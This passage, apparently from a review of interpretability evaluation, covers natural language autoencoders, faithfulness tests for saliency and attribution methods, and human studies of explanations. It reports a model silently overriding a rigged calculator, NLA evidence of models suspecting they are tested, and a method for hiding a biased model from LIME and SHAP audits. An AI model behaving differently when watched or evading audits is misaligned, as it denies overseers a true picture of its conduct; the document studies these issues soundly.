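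### False details and good reconstructions

NLA descriptions often include invented details. For the carrot couplet, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, by researchers in the summer 2026 cohort of the MATS training programme, reports that the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about a text's theme were right 64% of the time, compared with 28% for names and other entities and 24% for finer details.

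The MATS researchers also tested whether an NLA needs true descriptions to reconstruct activations well. They trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. One had the usual warm start. For the other, they told Claude to write descriptions that were related to the text but false. A judge model then checked each NLA's claims against texts not used in that NLA's training.

| Warm-start descriptions | Final FVE | True claims after the warm start | True claims at the end |
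|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberate falsehoods | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, although over 99% of the second one's claims were false. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary NLA less accurate than it was after the warm start. Part of the explanation may be that even Claude's false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA whose warm start used only the paragraph about that last word still reached an FVE of 0.67. Anyone with the transcript can already see the last word, so a high score can come largely from information the reader doesn't need.

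Invented details can also help the reconstructor. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a forum post about an NLA for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, reports that about 90% of the specific names, numbers and quotations in the NLA's descriptions were unsupported. Replacing them with others of the same kind still lowered the FVE by 0.219, compared with 0.072 for rewriting the topic and style. Even a wrong name can help the reconstructor narrow down the kind of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the trend was too noisy to identify which claims were false.

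These tests used smaller models than Anthropic's, and the Opus 4.6 NLA makes far more accurate claims than the one from the MATS experiment, although its FVE is lower, at 0.61. But that comparison also shows that FVE is a poor guide to whether an NLA's claims are true. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026), who offer public NLAs for two open-weight models, ask other researchers for tests that are harder to game.

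One remedy is to reward accuracy directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a judge model reward true claims and penalise false ones. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague, but doing it only for a final 50 rounds made the claims substantially more accurate with little loss elsewhere. However, the judge could only compare claims with the text and its likely continuations. Its instructions gave no reward or penalty for claims about the model's inner state, which auditors most need to trust.

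### Repeated themes and outside checks

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the false details and recommend reading descriptions for themes, especially those that recur at several tokens. They found that recurring claims about a text were more likely to be true, but they did not test this for claims about the model's reasoning. A verbalizer could repeat the same mistake at every token. Training may remove some repeated mistakes. In the MATS experiments, researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start description, and reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 rounds, probably because it took up space without helping reconstruction, but a false interpretation that varied with the activation might survive.

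The team also advises treating descriptions as hypotheses and confirming them by independent methods. In one example, Opus 4.6 used a rigged calculator that returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The researchers then traced which internal features had influenced the reply, and the results supported this account.

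Šekrst and Geld object that such checks are available mainly for ordinary behaviour, where auditors need NLAs least. Nobody can directly observe, for example, whether a model suspects it is being tested. NLA descriptions indicated this suspicion on 26% of problems from a coding benchmark but in under 1% of real conversations on Claude's website. The rate also tended to fall when researchers made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld argue that an activation representing "this prompt looks artificial" would produce the same pattern without any belief about being tested. The figures are good evidence that the model represents tests and real use differently, but weaker evidence of what it believes.

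A more basic worry, known as text inversion, is that the verbalizer merely recovers the text the model was reading and comments on it. Later research largely rules this out as a complete explanation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which versions of one model with different secret words read identical text, and the NLA's descriptions differed between versions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of versions with a secret word. Descriptions of the difference revealed the word for most versions.

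### Whether descriptions help predict behaviour

An activation description can contain real information about a model and still fail to explain its answer. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on unexpected behaviour found mostly in real conversations. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 answers. After an investigating agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

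The researchers collected many such experiments and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict, from the conversation, whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions did not improve with access to an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder. The result held for both target models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-8B, and with predictors from OpenAI and Google. NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that mattered and the behaviour. But of the edits that changed the behaviour, only 0.6% had a description that said one caused the other, according to a judge.

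This fits with the NLAs' success at finding secrets. A secret word stands out in a description because it appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually in the conversation, so it appears in the description alongside everything else the model has read.

Bazzani and Mossing had a similar difficulty when they used NLAs to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance stopped improving after 100 of 500 training rounds, and their changes to the method did not help. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

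People who can run the model can find that out by editing the prompt, as Karvonen and colleagues did for about $1–2 per investigation, excluding the cost of running the target model. But no clean edit can settle some questions, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed the model's behaviour. NLAs would be most valuable for those questions, but Karvonen and colleagues consider their result a bad sign there too.

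## Testing whether an explanation is true to the model

Explanations usually can't be checked against a correct answer, because nobody has an independent record of what drove an opaque model's output. Suppose a saliency map for a photograph of a bird highlights the sky. The model may have relied on the sky, or the map may be wrong. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that people cannot confidently tell a faulty explanation from a faulty model.

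Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. They change the input or the model and check whether the explanation fits what happens, or they build a test case where they already know what the model relies on.

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes features from the input, from highest score to lowest, and records the model's output after each removal. If the scores are right, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with an empty input and adds the features in the same order, so the output should rise quickly. Researchers usually plot the outputs as a curve and report the area under it, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

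The example of the refused loan applicant shows how a deletion test can go wrong. The table gives refusal scores for two lenders, one that refuses anyone with high debt or low income and one that refuses only people with both.

| Features removed | R = D + L − DL | R = DL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Debt or income | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |
| **Area under the deletion curve** | **0.75** | **0.25** |

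Removing any single feature has no effect at the first lender, so a one-feature deletion test would indicate that neither debt nor income matters, although SHAP gives each a score of 1/2. SHAP gives the same scores at the second lender, where removing one feature has a large effect. The scores are correct Shapley values in both cases, so the difference in area comes from the models. Researchers can only use these areas to compare explanations of the same model, and even that comparison would fail here because every ranking of debt and income, including a random one, would get the same area.

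Redundant features like these are common in real data. A network may be able to recognise a dog from either its ears or its muzzle, so covering only one of them changes the network's output little.

Deletion also produces strange inputs, as LIME does, so the output may fall even if the missing pixels didn't matter. Baer and colleagues cite studies in which the results depended on how the researchers removed features, differed between predicted classes, or changed with the version of the test. A method that uses grey patches to represent missing features has an advantage in a test that greys out patches.

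### Retraining after removal

One response to the strange inputs is to train a model on them. In a remove-and-retrain test, researchers delete the highest-scoring pixels from every training image, train a new model on what is left, and measure its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on images with gaps, a fall in accuracy should mean the deleted pixels contained useful information.

However, the new model may work differently from the one the explanation described. In the earlier population, everyone has either both problems or neither. If a lender's model uses only debt, an explanation that attributes its decisions entirely to debt is correct. But if a researcher deletes debt from every record and retrains, the new model can use income instead and make the same decisions. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the test rejects a correct explanation. Retraining is better suited to finding which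 features contain information that the others lack.

### Data with a known cause

Researchers can also add the cause of a prediction to the data themselves, as Kim and colleagues did by putting captions on photographs of zebras and taxis. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications that proposed ways to evaluate explanations. The most common approach, found in 119 of them, was to use data with a supposedly known answer.

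The "known answer" is often a region that people marked as important. Comparing a map with that region measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because the model may have relied on something else. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map will highlight the water and score badly. A map that highlights the middle of every photograph may score well, since the subject is usually there.

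Synthetic data with a planted cause is better, but a model can be accurate without using that cause. Kim and colleagues therefore also tested their networks without the captions. A stricter option is to explain a simple model whose formula is known. Even then the right answer may be unclear, since gradients, SHAP and LIME score the lending model's inputs differently and are all correct.

### Scrambling the model

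Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two checks that don't require knowing the correct explanation. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the researchers destroy that learning. In the first check, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training data, trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

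Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that gives sharper pictures by discarding negative values on the way back through the network. It failed, because its maps barely changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a photograph without using a trained model.

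The result for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The outline of a bird remained visible after they scrambled several blocks of layers, partly because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. But the scrambling mixed up which pixels counted for the label and which counted against it, so when the comparison took this into account, the similarity between the maps fell to about zero almost immediately.

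Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, later argued that the choice of photographs had affected the outcome of these checks. A typical test photograph shows one object in the centre. Even an untrained network responds to that object, so its map may look like the trained network's when the method is working properly.

They built a task in which the maps for a trained network and a random one should differ. Each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label always came from a fixed group of five classes that included espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for the random one, so it passed, as did plain gradients.

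Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found two further problems with the check in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. First, the check gives better scores to maps that change more, and random noise changes the most, so noisy methods have an unfair advantage. Second, a faithful map should stay partly the same. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, that surface cannot affect the output, however much the later layers are scrambled. Some networks also have connections that bypass a layer, so scrambling that layer may hardly change the output.

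Binder and colleagues covered parts of each image with a blurred copy and measured the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients on this test, which reverses the ranking from the randomisation checks. This doesn't prove that guided backpropagation is faithful, because covering parts of an image has the same problems as any other deletion test.

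None of these critics disputes that an explanation should depend on the model, but their objections undermine the use of the checks to rank methods or to reject one because of its results on ordinary photographs. Yona and Greenfeld add that even carefully designed checks may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods, since both methods they tested passed.

Researchers still use randomisation checks, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats randomisation as a complementary diagnostic and acknowledges its shortcomings. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a method whose maps can resemble the output of an edge detector, so it compares maps from a trained network and a fully random one on 100 photographs. The correlation was 0.28, and the selected regions overlapped by only about 4%. This is good evidence that the method does more than trace edges, but not that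 the maps are right, because pure noise would also pass this test, with a correlation of about zero.

### More than 400 measures

These tests are only a few of those available. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications and found more than 400 measures, which they sorted into 41 groups. The measures in 18 of these groups directly test whether an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, but researchers have not agreed on which to use. The literature search ended in January 2025, so there are probably more measures now.

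The vocabulary makes the results hard to compare, since researchers use the same word for different properties:

| Word | One use | Another use |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The explanation reflects the model's real reasoning | The explanation imitates the model's outputs |
| Stability | Similar inputs get similar explanations | Repeated runs on one input give the same explanation |
| Consistency | Repeated runs on one input give the same explanation | Different models trained on the same data get similar explanations |
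| Completeness | The explanation covers all of the model's reasoning | The scores add up to the change in the output |

Researchers also use different words for the same property. Some call it continuity, and others robustness, when similar inputs get similar explanations.

A company could truthfully advertise "high fidelity" and "high consistency" for an explanation method that only imitates the model's outputs and gives the same answer twice. The false rule about race in Rudin's example could meet both standards. Readers need to know what the researchers changed and what they measured, because they may not be able to tell either from the name of the measure.

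A score can also be meaningless on its own, because few of the measures have a threshold for a good explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues recommend comparing it with the score of a random explanation and using several different measures. They also warn about methods that generate explanations by optimising a measure. Many counterfactual searches, for example, minimise the distance from the original input, so a short distance is poor evidence that the explanation is good. They found published use of only two of the 41 groups for natural-language explanations.

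### Hiding a biased model from LIME and SHAP

In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer can make LIME and SHAP hide a model's bias. Both methods rely on unrealistic altered copies of real cases, and the developer trains a detector to recognise them. The detector then sends real cases to a biased model and altered copies to a harmless one.

Suppose a lender uses a model that refuses real applicants because of their race, and a second model that judges altered copies of their data by debt. LIME mostly tests altered copies, so its explanation is that debt matters and race does not. This is roughly true of the answers LIME received but false of every decision about a real person. A deletion test could confirm the explanation because it also uses altered copies.

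One defence is to fill in missing features with realistic values, so that a detector cannot pick out the altered copies. An auditor can also check whether the model behaves differently on real and altered cases, or ignore the explanations and compare decisions about real applicants who differ in race but have similar finances. All of these require many queries or records, so an applicant with a single explanation from the lender can do none of them.

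### Disagreement between methods

Explanations of the same output often conflict even when they are produced in good faith. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A rank correlation of 1 means that two methods put the features in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. With five features, the correlation is 0.5 if the second method reverses the first one's top three and swaps the other two, so a user would get two different answers about which feature matters most.

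Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being broken. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which explanation is correct, because the methods define importance differently. But the disagreement lets a lender choose among several defensible explanations. Agreement between methods doesn't show that an explanation is true to the model either, since two methods with the same unsuitable baseline can give the same misleading answer.

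### What the scores cannot reveal

Better software would not fix all of these problems. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau and colleagues, concerns methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity (a property close to Shapley's additivity axiom), including SHAP and integrated gradients.

An example with one feature shows the difficulty. Suppose a lender's approval score depends only on income, scaled so that the baseline is 0 and the applicant's income is 1. The table compares two possible models.

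| Income | Model A: x | Model B: 3x − 2x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (applicant) | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 (after a small pay rise) | 1.1 | 0.88 |

Both models' outputs rise by 1 between the baseline and the applicant, so any complete method gives income a score of 1 in both. Yet a small pay rise would help the applicant under model A and hurt under model B, and the applicant cannot tell from the score which model the lender has.

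Bilodeau and colleagues prove that inferring how a model behaves from such scores can be no better than guessing. Their second assumption is that the model comes from a moderately rich class that includes functions that can bend like model B. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The theorem does not imply that the scores always fail. If the applicant knew that a higher income never lowers the approval score, model B would be impossible and the score of 1 would be more useful.

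Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what a person can learn from an explanation with certainty. The person starts with a class of models that the real one might belong to, such as all decision trees, and sees one prediction. An explanation is informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that was still possible after seeing the prediction. This is a low bar, but common explanations don't clear it when the class is complex enough:

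| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Smooth functions whose slope can change arbitrarily fast | Functions with limits on the slope and on how fast it changes |
| SHAP (marginal version) | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees with a depth limit |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | Decision trees of any depth, and continuous functions | Decision trees with a depth limit |
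| Counterfactual that is certainly the nearest | | Decision trees of any depth, and continuous functions |

The proof for gradients works by bending the function in a tiny region around the explained case. Any function can be given any slope there without changing its output on any finite set of other cases, so the slope doesn't rule out any outputs on those cases. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the same bending works around any finite number of cases.

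The last row is an exception to the idea that only simple models have informative explanations. If a counterfactual is known to be the nearest, every closer input must get the original decision. The lender gave the refused applicant this kind of guarantee by saying that "neither change alone would have been enough." Most search programs cannot give it because they stop at a nearby counterfactual without proving that none is nearer.

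Günther and colleagues set a demanding standard by requiring an explanation to exclude possibilities with certainty. A network trained on real loans is unlikely to treat one applicant as a special case, so an explanation may still be good evidence in practice. Their results cover only tabular data, and they leave text and language models to later research. They accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for debugging and exploring data, but their objection is stronger for a refused applicant, who may act on the explanation and usually cannot find out how complicated the lender's model is.

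Simple models can also be hard to explain faithfully when their features are correlated. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If everyone with high debt also has a low income, training might produce a model that uses debt or an equally accurate one that uses income. A faithful ranking has to change with the model, so a ranking that stays the same is wrong about at least one of them. The remaining option is to leave debt and income unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete. This limit matters most to people who want to learn about borrowers in general, since an applicant needs to know only about the model that made the decision.

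### Starting from a stated question

These theorems leave several options open. A lender can publish facts that make an explanation informative, such as a limit on how quickly the score can change near the applicant's case. *Sum-of-Parts* shows that scoring groups of features together avoids the failure it proves for single features. Gradients also reliably show what a very small change would do. In the pay-rise example, the gradient at the applicant's income is +1 for model A and −1 for model B, so it distinguishes the two models, which SHAP cannot do. The gradient would still be a poor guide to the effect of doubling the income.

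Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question before querying the model directly. If the refused applicant wants to know whether paying off the debt would be enough, the lender can run the model once with D = 0 and L = 1. It returns R = 1, so paying off the debt would not be enough. For a broader question, such as how often a £5,000 pay rise would reverse a refusal, the lender could rerun the model for 100 randomly chosen refused applicants with £5,000 added to their pay. The estimate would typically be off by no more than about five percentage points. The lender would still have to choose realistic cases, and someone outside the company would need permission to run the queries.

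## Testing whether people understand the model better

The tests in the previous section compare an explanation with the model, so they can't show whether anyone who reads the explanation learns from it. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels:

- **Application-grounded:** people do the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with and without explanations.
- **Human-grounded:** people do a simplified task, such as predicting what the model will output.
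- **Functionally grounded:** no people take part. Researchers calculate a score instead, such as the area under a deletion curve.

Testing explanations on the real task gives the strongest evidence, but experts' time is expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend a demanding baseline for these tests, namely how much explanations written by people help others do the same task. Simplified tasks are cheaper to test because almost anyone can take part. Tests that use a calculated score instead of people are the cheapest, and Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the score. Researchers have mostly skipped this validation. Baer and colleagues note that most technical work relies on calculated scores and assumes that a better score means better understanding.

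### How to build a simulation study

Most tests of how well people understand a model use forward or counterfactual simulation, in which people predict the model's output. Several mistakes can make the results meaningless.

When people are asked to predict a model's output, the explanation may give away the answer. A LIME chart usually shows the probability that the model assigned to its output, so a participant who sees the chart can read off the prediction without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal list three earlier studies that tested people on the same cases that the studies had explained to them. To avoid this, Hase and Bansal explained one set of cases and tested people on another. In their counterfactual test, they explained the original input and asked about an edited version.

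People may also be able to predict a model's outputs without help. Hase and Bansal used a classifier that judged whether film reviews were positive and was right about 81% of the time. Someone who ignored the classifier and judged the reviews well could therefore predict about 81% of its outputs. Hase and Bansal made sure the classifier was wrong on half of the test cases, so this strategy would score 50%. The same problem would arise with the lender that approved 60 of its 100 applicants, since anyone who always predicted approval would be right 60% of the time.

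Improvement from practice can also be mistaken for better understanding. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, participants studied 16 examples of the model's behaviour and predicted its outputs on new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) object in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that people may do better simply because it is their second attempt.

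Colin and colleagues used separate groups instead, which requires more participants because some groups happen to contain more able people. They also added a control group, whose heatmaps highlighted whatever was visually conspicuous in a photograph, regardless of the model. If those maps had helped as much as real ones, the benefit would have come from looking at the photographs more carefully.

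### Small and uneven gains

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions from 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Besides LIME, the students saw three other kinds of explanation and a combination of all four. Anchor gives a condition that makes the output very likely, such as the presence of a certain word. The edit path shows small changes that lead to a different output. The prototype is a similar training example and came from a separate network built to classify by prototypes.

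Without explanations, the students predicted 62.7% of outputs correctly for the reviews and 70.7% for income. The table shows how many percentage points they gained or lost with explanations.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Edit path | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only LIME's gain on income was statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test instead, prototypes also had a significant gain of 9.5 points in counterfactual simulation. These two significant gains came from 20 comparisons, which would produce about one significant result on average even if no explanation helped. But most estimates were uncertain by about nine points or more in either direction, so the study could easily have missed a useful effect.

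One test item shows how an accurate explanation can fail to help people predict a model's output. The classifier had rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's explanation was the single word "bittersweet". When the review was edited to replace "bittersweet" with "teary" and change two other words, the model rated it negative. Only 7 of 13 students predicted this after seeing their explanations. Anchor's rule applies only when "bittersweet" is present, so it didn't cover the edited review. Similarly, the refused loan applicant who hears only that high debt is enough for a refusal can't tell whether lower debt would lead to approval.

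### When the explanation is the model itself

An explanation may fail to help people because it is inaccurate or because they cannot use it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) ruled out the first possibility by showing people the model's actual formula. Its four experiments involved 3,800 people in total.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments in New York. Most had help from a linear regression that used either two or eight features, with its formula either shown or hidden. All versions gave the same predictions for the test apartments, so only the presentation differed. Participants guessed each prediction before seeing it.

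People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. In a later analysis of the first two experiments, those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, worse even than people who saw no formula. With eight coefficients, a complete and perfectly faithful explanation made the model harder to predict.

Being able to predict the model also didn't help people notice its mistakes. Two of the apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's prices for them were much too high. People who could see the formula were less likely to correct these prices. In the fourth experiment, the difference essentially disappeared when a message pointed out that the apartments were unusual, which suggests the formula had distracted people from the apartments.

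### Heatmaps help when the location gives the reason

Colin and colleagues tested heatmaps on three image tasks with 1,150 participants in total. Each group had about 30 people after uncooperative participants were excluded. Participants saw photographs with the model's outputs, and most groups also saw heatmaps. They then predicted the model's outputs on new photographs without heatmaps. The table gives each group's average accuracy over three rounds.

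| Heatmap during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Conspicuous regions (control) | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradients | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

The model that distinguished huskies from wolves relied on the background, such as snow or grass. A map that highlights snow instead of the animal makes this rule almost obvious, and Grad-CAM raised accuracy by 21 points. The leaves were hard for non-experts to tell apart, and the four methods in the table raised accuracy by 7 to 10 points. The control maps barely helped on either task, so these gains came from information about the model.

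The everyday photographs came from ImageNet, a standard image collection, and the model had misclassified half of them. No method helped with these photographs, and people who saw Grad-CAM maps did worse than people who saw none. Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps tended to fail when they were visually complex or when people couldn't tell what in the highlighted area mattered.

These properties predicted failure better than the usual measures of faithfulness, none of which predicted when a method would help people. This is a serious problem for anyone who chooses explanation methods by their faithfulness scores. But it does not show that faithfulness is irrelevant to understanding, because the methods also differ in appearance. Grad-CAM produces smooth patches and plain gradients produce speckles, so a less faithful method could help people more just because it is easier to read.

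### Heatmaps with known errors

Baer and colleagues separated faithfulness from appearance by building the errors into the heatmaps. They showed 200 people curves that looked like records of a changing measurement and told them that an AI sorted the curves into two classes, though no AI was involved. Each curve followed a random path of 200 points, to which the researchers had added either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) covering 30 points.

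The random path had its own peaks and valleys, so the important peak or valley was hard to find without a heatmap. The heatmap showed where it was but not which of the two it was, so participants could keep the heatmap during the test without seeing the answer.

One group saw heatmaps that marked the right place. For the other groups, the researchers shifted the highlighted region sideways, so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right place. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike. Participants made 20 practice predictions with feedback and then 20 test predictions without it. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

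| Correctness of heatmap | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%, and also lower at 70% than at 85%. It barely changed between 70% and 55%, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a fall of 0.10, or two extra errors in 20 predictions. They suggest a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further drops in correctness make little difference to accuracy.

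The lack of change below 70% is weaker evidence for a threshold than it seems. People with 70% correct heatmaps already scored close to chance, so their accuracy may have had no room to fall. A further drop of 0.10 would have put them below chance. Above 70%, accuracy fell by similar amounts at each of the two steps, 0.066 and 0.081, which would also fit a steady decline.

It is unclear whether scores fell when the share of correct heatmaps dropped from 100% to 85%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.148 to a rise of 0.017, or from about three fewer correct answers out of 20 to slightly more. The result is uncertain partly because scores varied so much among the 51 people with perfect heatmaps. Of these, 23 scored at least 0.8 and many of the others were near chance, so few scored close to the average of 0.690. With 70% or 55% correct heatmaps, nobody scored above 0.75. Faulty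 heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

This uncertainty matters because real explanation methods could plausibly differ by 15 points of correctness, and the study doesn't show whether an improvement of that size would benefit users.

Only 14 of the 51 people with perfect heatmaps could name the rule. Most of the others had probably not learned it, since 28 people scored below 0.8 and only two of them named it. A perfect heatmap shows where to look, but people still had to discover that the curve's shape there was what mattered. Six people in this group described only the heatmap, not the curve underneath.

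Of the 23 people who predicted well, scoring at least 0.8, 12 named the rule, nine gave a wrong one and two reported no pattern. The other 11 may have learned to respond to a shape without knowing what they were responding to, or they may have known and struggled to put it into words. A short written answer is not enough to tell which.

The study had no group without heatmaps, so it does not show whether a 55% correct heatmap is worse than none. It also used a simple rule and curves that were deliberately unfamiliar to the participants. With photographs, people can often make up for a poor heatmap by recognising the object.

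### Self-explanations and human readers

Language models can generate explanations in sentences, so people do not have to interpret coloured patches. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether these explanations make a model easier to predict. They showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question and the answer that GPT-4, a 2023 model, had given. The volunteers predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it.

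The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that chance could easily produce with about 700 predictions in each phase. Hong and Roth's conclusion that explanations improve people's predictions seems too strong for these results. Yet the volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The results also depended on how the researchers wrote the related question. Without explanations, people were right 82% of the time when the question changed only a quantity, such as "all" to "some", but only 36% when it changed an assumption, as in "If A is not B but C". Explanations helped most, by 6 points, when the question added background facts. On one set of questions written by a language model, people did 2 points worse with explanations. These differences are rough because there were only 100 predictions of each kind in each phase, but they show that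 a researcher could make a task too easy or too hard for explanations to matter.

The volunteers' comments suggest when explanations help. One explanation mentioned a programme that provides free school lunches to eligible students. The related question was about who is guaranteed a lunch, so the volunteer could apply the stated criterion. Other explanations didn't mention the condition that had changed, and some led people to predict incorrectly. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

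The study gives reason not to assume that a fluent explanation helps readers predict what a model will do. GPT-4 is old, though, and a newer model might explain itself better.

### Language models in place of human subjects

Mayne and colleagues calculated their normalized simulatability gain entirely from language models' predictions. Hong and Roth used both people and language models as judges, so their study helps show whether such predictions can replace people's.

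Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker language model by about 31 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15, compared with 2 points for people. The figures are not strictly comparable because the language models judged explanations from three models on a larger set of questions. The language models also seem to have been allowed to decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from guessing more often.

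A better comparison uses only the questions that people answered. On those, a language model's prediction matched the human one 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. Random guessing would match 50% of the time, so the language model was a poor guide to what an individual person would predict.

The gain also depends heavily on which language model makes the predictions. The stronger judge gained less because it could already predict many answers without help. Mayne and colleagues found the same pattern among their five predictors. A researcher could therefore report a large or small benefit from the same explanations, depending on which judge they chose.

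A test with a language model estimates how much useful information an attentive reader could extract from an explanation. People may skim, forget or misread it, and they bring different background knowledge. Language models are still useful for comparing thousands of explanations before a smaller test on people. But by Doshi-Velez and Kim's standard, a test with a language model is a proxy that experiments with people must first validate. Hong and Roth's results do not validate it.

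### Feeling that one understands

People often think they understand how something works better than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Xuan and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Chromik and colleagues applied this idea to AI explanations. Participants who saw explanations of single outputs drew conclusions about how the model behaves in general. A loan applicant who learns that debt decided one case might feel they know how the lender treats everyone.

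Technical training does not remove the problem. Xuan and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, who found that data scientists widely misused interpretability tools. Collaris and colleagues found that practitioners' expectations of feature attributions often conflicted with the assumptions behind the methods.

People can rate their understanding highly even when it is poor. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 59% of people with perfect heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37% of those whose heatmaps were 55% correct, even though the latter group's predictions were barely better than guesses. Among people with perfect heatmaps, those who gave higher ratings tended to predict somewhat better, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.43 depending on the question. In the other groups, most of the correlations were close to zero, so ratings were least informative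 when the heatmaps were faulty and a designer would most need to know about the problem.

Hase and Bansal asked students to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. The combined explanations got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve the students' predictions of that output. On the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 on the seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so the true relationship could be small or absent.

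Some researchers nevertheless use ratings as the main result. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven explanation charts, including SHAP and LIME, with and without a text by GPT-5.6 Sol that explained how to read them. The text raised self-rated understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale and trust in the model's prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. The ratings rose for all seven charts, and an earlier study with 63 people and a different language model had similar results.

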